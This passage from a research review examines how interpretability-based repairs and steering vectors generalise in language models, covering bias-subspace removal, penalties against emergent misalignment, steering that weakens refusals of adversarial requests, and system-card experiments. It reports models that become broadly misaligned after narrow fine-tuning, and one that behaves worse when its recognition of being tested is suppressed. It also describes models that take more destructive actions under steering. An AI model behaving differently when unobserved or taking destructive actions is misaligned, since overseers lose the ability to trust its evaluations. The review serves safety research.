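They then used a subspace from the admissions task in three new settings. The table gives the bias score, with the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points in brackets:

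| New setting | Unchanged | Race averaged | Random subspace removed | All activity averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 7.3 | 2.7 (+4) | 4.0 (+6) | 20.7 (−38) |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 (−37) | 6.5 (+23) | 15.2 (−8) |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 (+21) | 23.0 (−5) | 5.1 (+16) |

When the profile became a bulleted list, the bias score fell by two thirds, but only because the model's acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%. Anyone checking only a fairness score would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

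Nguyen and Tan count the job applications as a case where the repair generalised. However, removing a random subspace achieved about 72% of the same improvement, which weakens the evidence. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the race subspace did hardly better than averaging all of the layer's activity. Nguyen and Tan did not test whether the repaired model relied more on another cue. Results for the second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, were even weaker.

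Several differences could explain why the later repair held up better. Karvonen and Marks used much larger models and took their directions from varied scenarios, while Nguyen and Tan trained their subspace on a single template. The later repair also changed one direction per attribute throughout the network. Nguyen and Tan's race subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at one layer, so it probably contained much besides race. On both original tasks, removing a random subspace of that size made the model reject every applicant. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

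### Blocking features during fine-tuning

These repairs all edit a model after training. Developers can also intervene during training, so that the model never comes to depend on the unwanted feature. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the model's activity during fine-tuning. The model then has to fit the training examples without using those directions.

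In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) developed a related method that finds the features automatically and penalises changes in them. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to give wrong financial advice. They wanted the model to learn this without becoming harmful on other subjects, so they counted wrong financial advice as a success.

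To find the features, the researchers compared the original model with a misaligned version and listed the sparse autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. They kept a feature only if adding its direction to the original model's activity made that model worse and subtracting it from the misaligned model's activity made that model better. They ranked the remaining features by how strongly each could affect behaviour without making the text incoherent, and chose 20.

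They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty. For a feature that increases with misalignment, let $z$ be its activity in the model being trained and $z_0$ its activity in the original. The penalty is

$$\lambda\,\max(0,\; z - z_0)^2$$

If the original activity is 2, a rise to 5 adds a penalty of $9\lambda$ and a fall to 1 adds none. For features that decrease with misalignment, the penalty applies to falls instead.

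Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40%. A moderate penalty on the unwanted features lowered the rate to 21%. A very strong penalty lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers then became incoherent. Penalising random features did not help.

Penalizing the same 20 features also worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model on six other kinds of bad examples, including health advice, legal advice and insecure code. On average, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, raised incoherence by 2.7 points and lowered success at the intended task by 4%. The final test used new prompts, but they were broadly similar to those used to choose the features, since both sets covered general subjects.

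### When training finds another route

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's main results come from a single pass through the training data. When they trained for more passes, misaligned behaviour gradually returned, even with strong penalties.

They then looked for the replacement, which no other study here did in comparable detail. Misalignment returned even when they froze the layers after the penalised one, so its return did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. It disappeared when they substituted the original model's activity at the penalised layer as the model wrote each word. The harmful signal was therefore already present at that layer, even though the penalty still suppressed the 20 features.

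The team repeated the search on the newly misaligned model and found other features at the same layer that could also influence its behaviour. When they penalised the old and new features together in another long training run, misalignment stayed lower. This is strong evidence that training had produced the misalignment through features the first repair did not cover.

SHIFT held up under further training, but its test differed greatly from Ustaomeroglu and Qu's. Marks and colleagues refitted only a linear layer, which could only recombine existing features, on top of a frozen language model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the language model itself, on examples that still reinforced bad advice. A repair is probably at more risk if later training can change the layers that produce the features, and if the new data still reinforce the behaviour the repair was meant to prevent.

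### A direction from another dataset

Developers might hope to find a direction for misalignment once and use it to repair many models. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this with two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code. They removed a direction from the medical version and measured how often it gave misaligned but coherent answers:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
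|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The medical model's own | 1.3% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.3% |

The borrowed direction more than tripled the problem it was supposed to fix. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77.

The format of the training data seems to matter as well as its content. In a Qwen model, rewriting the same bad medical advice as computer code lowered the similarity between the old and new directions to 0.46.

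The features in *BLOCK-EM* did carry over from financial advice to insecure code, so a repair can still work when the format changes. That study used a different model and penalised 20 features during training instead of removing one direction afterwards. Li, Dai and colleagues report the harmful transfer for one model and one pair of datasets, and did not investigate which features produced the extra misaligned answers.

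## Steering the safety behaviour of language models on unfamiliar inputs

The repairs to hiring decisions removed a direction from a model's activity. Developers can also add one, for instance to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. Such steering often works as intended on new prompts, but it can also weaken safeguards that seemed intact on familiar prompts.

### How a steering vector works

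To make a steering vector, developers collect examples of a behaviour and examples of its opposite, and record the model's activity at one layer for each. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

While the model runs, they add the vector to its activity $h$ at that layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In an invented example, a model's activity consists of two numbers. The first measures how alarming a request sounds, the second measures how harmful it is, and the model refuses when their sum is more than 5. It therefore refuses some harmless requests, such as a question about making a prop knife for a play. For harmless requests, the activity averages (5, 2) when the model refuses and (2, 1) when it answers. Subtracting the first average from the second gives a steering vector of (−3, −1), and adding it at a strength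 of 1 lowers every request's total by 4.

| Request | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, sounds alarming | (5, 1), refuses | (2, 0), answers |
| Harmful, sounds alarming | (5, 6), refuses | (2, 5), refuses |
| Harmful, sounds innocent | (1, 5), refuses | (−2, 4), answers |

The vector corrects the model's behaviour on the first kind of request and doesn't change it on the second, but it overcorrects on the third. A developer who tested only the first two kinds would find nothing wrong.

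### Early tests and what has changed

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering vectors for 40 behaviours on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, using multiple-choice questions. It measured how much steering raised the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour. In several datasets, the vector lowered that preference on almost half the questions, which an average over all questions would hide.

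Some of the vectors apparently encoded a shortcut based on the answer letter. The team had balanced the letters when making the vectors, but many still worked better when the desired answer was "A" than when it was "B", or the reverse.

The team then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the average effect was smaller. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This limits their use, because developers mostly want steering for situations where a model does not behave as they want.

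Both models are now long out of date, and later work has partly explained the failures. Braun (2026) studied 36 such datasets with Llama 2 7B in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of examples were well separated along the vector. Developers can check both before they use a vector. Braun suggests that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

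Some newer steering vectors transfer well to different tasks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) built a vector for stated confidence from maths questions alone. The vector also changed the confidence that models stated on three sets of general questions, without adaptation.

But success on the training data may be a poor guide to such transfer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make models acknowledge cues from the prompt in their written reasoning. Their effect depended mainly on the test setting, and some vectors worked on new data even though they had no effect on the data they came from. Tan and colleagues had found a strong link between success on the training data and success on new data, but they changed only the instructions around the same kind of question.

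Researchers now measure the side effects of steering as well as whether its intended effect transfers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes calculating how much of the overall effect in English remains in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, and tracking losses in fluency and in following instructions. Side effects matter most when a safeguard is closely related to the behaviour being steered.

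### Fewer needless refusals, weaker safeguards

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call steering specific if it changes only the intended behaviour, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity:** the model still writes fluently and does as well as before on unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity:** it keeps a closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.
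- **Robust specificity:** it keeps that related behaviour when the inputs change, for example when someone words a harmful request so as to get past the safeguards.

The study tested five steering methods on four models from 2024 with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each method used 256 training examples. In the main experiment, these included refusals of harmful requests, so that the steered models would still refuse such requests.

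The first goal was to reduce needless refusals. The table shows each score before and after steering with the simplest method, the difference between averages. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, and a score of 1 is the safest.

| Model | Harmless requests answered, familiar source | Harmless requests answered, new source | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on adversarial requests |
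|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.64 → 0.95 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The intended effect carried over to harmless requests from a new source, and the models mostly passed the ordinary checks. Safety on plain harmful requests changed by −0.10 to +0.05 across all methods and models. Scores on general knowledge and maths changed by at most 0.08, except that one method cut Qwen's knowledge score from 0.62 to 0.33 and its maths score from 0.19 to 0.02. But safety on adversarial requests fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method.

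The second goal was more faithful answers. When a question comes with a text that contradicts what the model learned in training, the model should follow the text. The related behaviour to preserve was answering from memory when there is no text. In the changed test, the text was about the same topic but did not contain the answer, such as a sentence about the 1996 basketball champions with a question about 1994. These are the shares of correct answers for the simplest method:

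| Model | Text contradicts memory | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.25 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.55 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.04 |
| Llama 3B | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.22 → 0.04 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.01 |

Again, every combination of model and method did better on the intended task but lost 0.10 to 0.25 on the changed test. Steering seems to have made the models rely on any text they were given, whether or not it answered the question.

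To find out why the safeguards weakened, Goyal and Daumé plotted the models' internal activity for different kinds of request. Adversarial requests lay closer to harmless ones than plain harmful requests did. A vector that moves harmless requests towards an answer could therefore do the same to adversarial requests, as it did with the third request in the invented example. The plots show only two dimensions of the activity at one layer, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

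Training on refusals of plain harmful requests did not prevent safety on adversarial requests from falling. For the simplest method in Llama 8B, it fell by 0.28 whether or not the training included these refusals. Methods that reduced needless refusals more also tended to reduce adversarial safety more. In Qwen, the method with the smallest gain on familiar harmless requests (0.04) reduced adversarial safety by 0.05, while the three with the largest gain (0.10) reduced it by between 0.14 and 0.18.

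The study compared steered models only with unsteered ones. Other ways of making a model less cautious, such as fine-tuning or a new system prompt, might weaken the safeguards just as much.

These results show damage to a wanted behaviour, one of the four ways a repair can fail at a new site. They are not evidence of relocation, because Goyal and Daumé did not identify a replacement feature that the models relied on more after steering.

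### Vectors for unrelated traits

Steering can affect safety even when the intended change is unrelated to refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then counted how often the models gave harmful answers.

Steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful requests, but some traits raised it by more than 30 points on adversarial ones. The largest changes in the study were an increase of 57 points and a decrease of 50.

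Vectors that pointed along the model's refusal direction, which is the average activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, made harmful answers rarer, and vectors that pointed against it made them more common. For one type of adversarial request, the correlation between a vector's overlap with the refusal direction and its effect on harmful answers was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models. The smallest model showed no clear relation. The published p-values imply only about nine vectors per model, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the five models agree.

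The team then removed the overlap from each vector before using it. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction with length one, the corrected vector is

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

For example, if $\hat r$ is (1, 0), the vector (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), which no longer pushes directly against refusal.

This correction reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B, the average change on one type of adversarial request fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. So although the overlap predicts the side effect well, it accounts for only a small part of it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild what the correction removed. In either case, the original steering damages a wanted behaviour, and the correction is too incomplete to prevent most of the damage.

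Anyone who measures only harmful answers could mistake a model that refuses more requests of every kind for a safer one. Qwen models steered towards opposing LGBTQ rights gave fewer harmful answers, but they also refused many more harmless requests. Steering the models towards self-awareness led them to give more harmful answers and refuse fewer harmless requests.

### Steering only when a prompt looks unsafe

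Adding a fixed vector shifts the model's activity by the same amount on every input, including inputs that need no correction. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by applying a vector only when the model's activity resembles its activity on unsafe examples. They worked with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal, so they tried to make both the steps and the answer safer.

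They scored reasoning and answers on 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. For each principle $k$, they calculated the model's average activity on unsafe examples, $\mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}$, and on safer versions that the same model had written for the same prompts, $\mu_k^{\text{safe}}$. The direction $v_k$ points from the unsafe average to the safe one and has length one. For a new prompt with activity $h$, they calculated

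$$g_k = \lVert h-\mu_k^{\text{safe}}\rVert - \lVert h-\mu_k^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert$$

and steered only along the directions for which $g_k$ was above zero:

$$h' = h + \alpha\sum_{k:\,g_k>0} v_k$$

Suppose the safe average for a principle is (1, 1) and the unsafe average is (5, 1). A prompt at (4, 1) is 3 units from the safe average and 1 unit from the unsafe one, so $g_k$ is 2 and the method applies the direction, which pushes the model towards safety. For a prompt at (2, 1), $g_k$ is −2 and the method does not apply the direction.

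The team built the directions from about 41,000 prompts out of seven public collections. They tested them on about 2,000 other prompts from the same collections and a similar number from four new ones. The table counts unsafe outputs before and after steering:

| Prompts | Model | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
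| | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| | MiMo 7B | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| New collections | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| | MiMo 7B | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Unsafe answers fell by 17% to 44% on the familiar collections and by 20% to 48% on the new ones. The benefit was not generally smaller on the new collections, which is good evidence that the method works beyond the collections it was built from. But many unsafe answers remained. The two DeepSeek models still gave unsafe answers to about one in six prompts from the new collections.

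Two language models graded the outputs, and they agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. But such graders can give good safety scores to useless text. When the team steered the 7B DeepSeek model repeatedly during its first eight tokens, the safety scores were better than with the chosen method, but the team rejected that version because the text became repetitive or went off topic.

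With the chosen method, the 7B DeepSeek model lost only 1.8 percentage points on average across three tests of reasoning, maths and knowledge. MiMo became safer but lost more on these tests, especially in maths and knowledge. None of the tests measured whether the models refused more harmless requests, which would be the most likely side effect of steering towards safety.

### What the selective rule contributed

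The team also compared selective steering with applying all 20 directions to every prompt. In the 1.5B model, the share of unsafe outputs fell by 45 percentage points with selection and by 5 without it. In the 7B model, it fell by 40 points with selection and by 25 without it. Each comparison used only 20 prompts, so the 15-point difference in the 7B model amounts to three prompts.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the safety directions themselves. The team changed the model's activity once, at its last layer, just before it began to write. In a standard language model, the last layer's output affects only the choice of the next word fragment. So if the paper's description is exact, steering could influence the rest of the text only through the first fragment.

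A different opening can be enough to turn a harmful answer into a refusal. But each active direction added a change twice as long as the original activity, and a random change of that size might also disrupt a harmful answer. The team varied the strength, layer, selection rule and timing, but did not report a test with random directions.

The paper is also inconsistent about which part of the prompt the selection rule uses. One passage gives the first eight word fragments and another gives the last eight. If the rule uses only the first eight, it cannot respond to a harmful request that comes later in the prompt.

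### How unfamiliar the test prompts were

In the tests by Li, Hou and colleagues, the unsteered 7B DeepSeek model gave 632 unsafe answers on the new prompts and 360 on the familiar ones, so the two sets did differ. But both consisted of English prompts from public safety datasets and went through the same filters and graders. The data used to build the directions already included adversarial requests and real conversations with users, so the new prompts differed mainly in source and style.

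Goyal and Daumé tested a larger change, using adversarial prompts to evaluate steering methods whose training examples included plain harmful requests but no adversarial ones. Their harmless requests from a new source were a smaller change, more like the one in *Chain of Risk*, and the intended effect mostly survived, as it did there.

The two studies also steered in opposite directions. Goyal and Daumé made models more willing to answer, which can weaken refusals, while Li, Hou and colleagues pushed models away from unsafe outputs, which can make them less helpful. Li, Hou and colleagues' success on new prompts therefore does not show that selective steering would solve the problem Goyal and Daumé found. A direct test would use the selective rule to reduce needless refusals, then measure safety on kinds of adversarial request absent from the training data.

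Goyal and Daumé consider adding adversarial requests to the tuning data, but warn that this may not protect against new attacks. Including more kinds of prompt leaves fewer that are unfamiliar to the model, but attackers can keep looking for kinds the data doesn't cover.

### Persona vectors and released models

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which apply the same idea to character traits. The method needs only a written description of a trait to produce the two groups of examples, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The vector is again the difference between the groups' averages. Developers can use it to monitor a trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced.

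Developers can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the model itself. This method, called preventative steering, is the opposite of concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the unwanted direction during training. A new fact and an invented one both lie outside what a model has learned, so teaching it new facts may also make it more willing to state things it is unsure of. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tests whether preventative steering can stop this side effect.

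Anthropic has also used steering to examine models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this made the model less likely to mention that it might be in a test, but sometimes more likely to give misaligned responses. Recognising a test may therefore have worked somewhat like a shortcut, since it accompanied good behaviour in the tests but would often be absent in ordinary use.

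A later case suggests that the effects of steering a model can be hard to predict from a vector's name. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes experiments with vectors for emotions and character traits. Steering towards calm made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or caution had the opposite effect.

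In both cases, Anthropic used steering as a research tool, not as a permanent repair. The experiments did not measure a released model running with a steering vector, so they cannot show whether such a repair would keep working on ordinary users' prompts.
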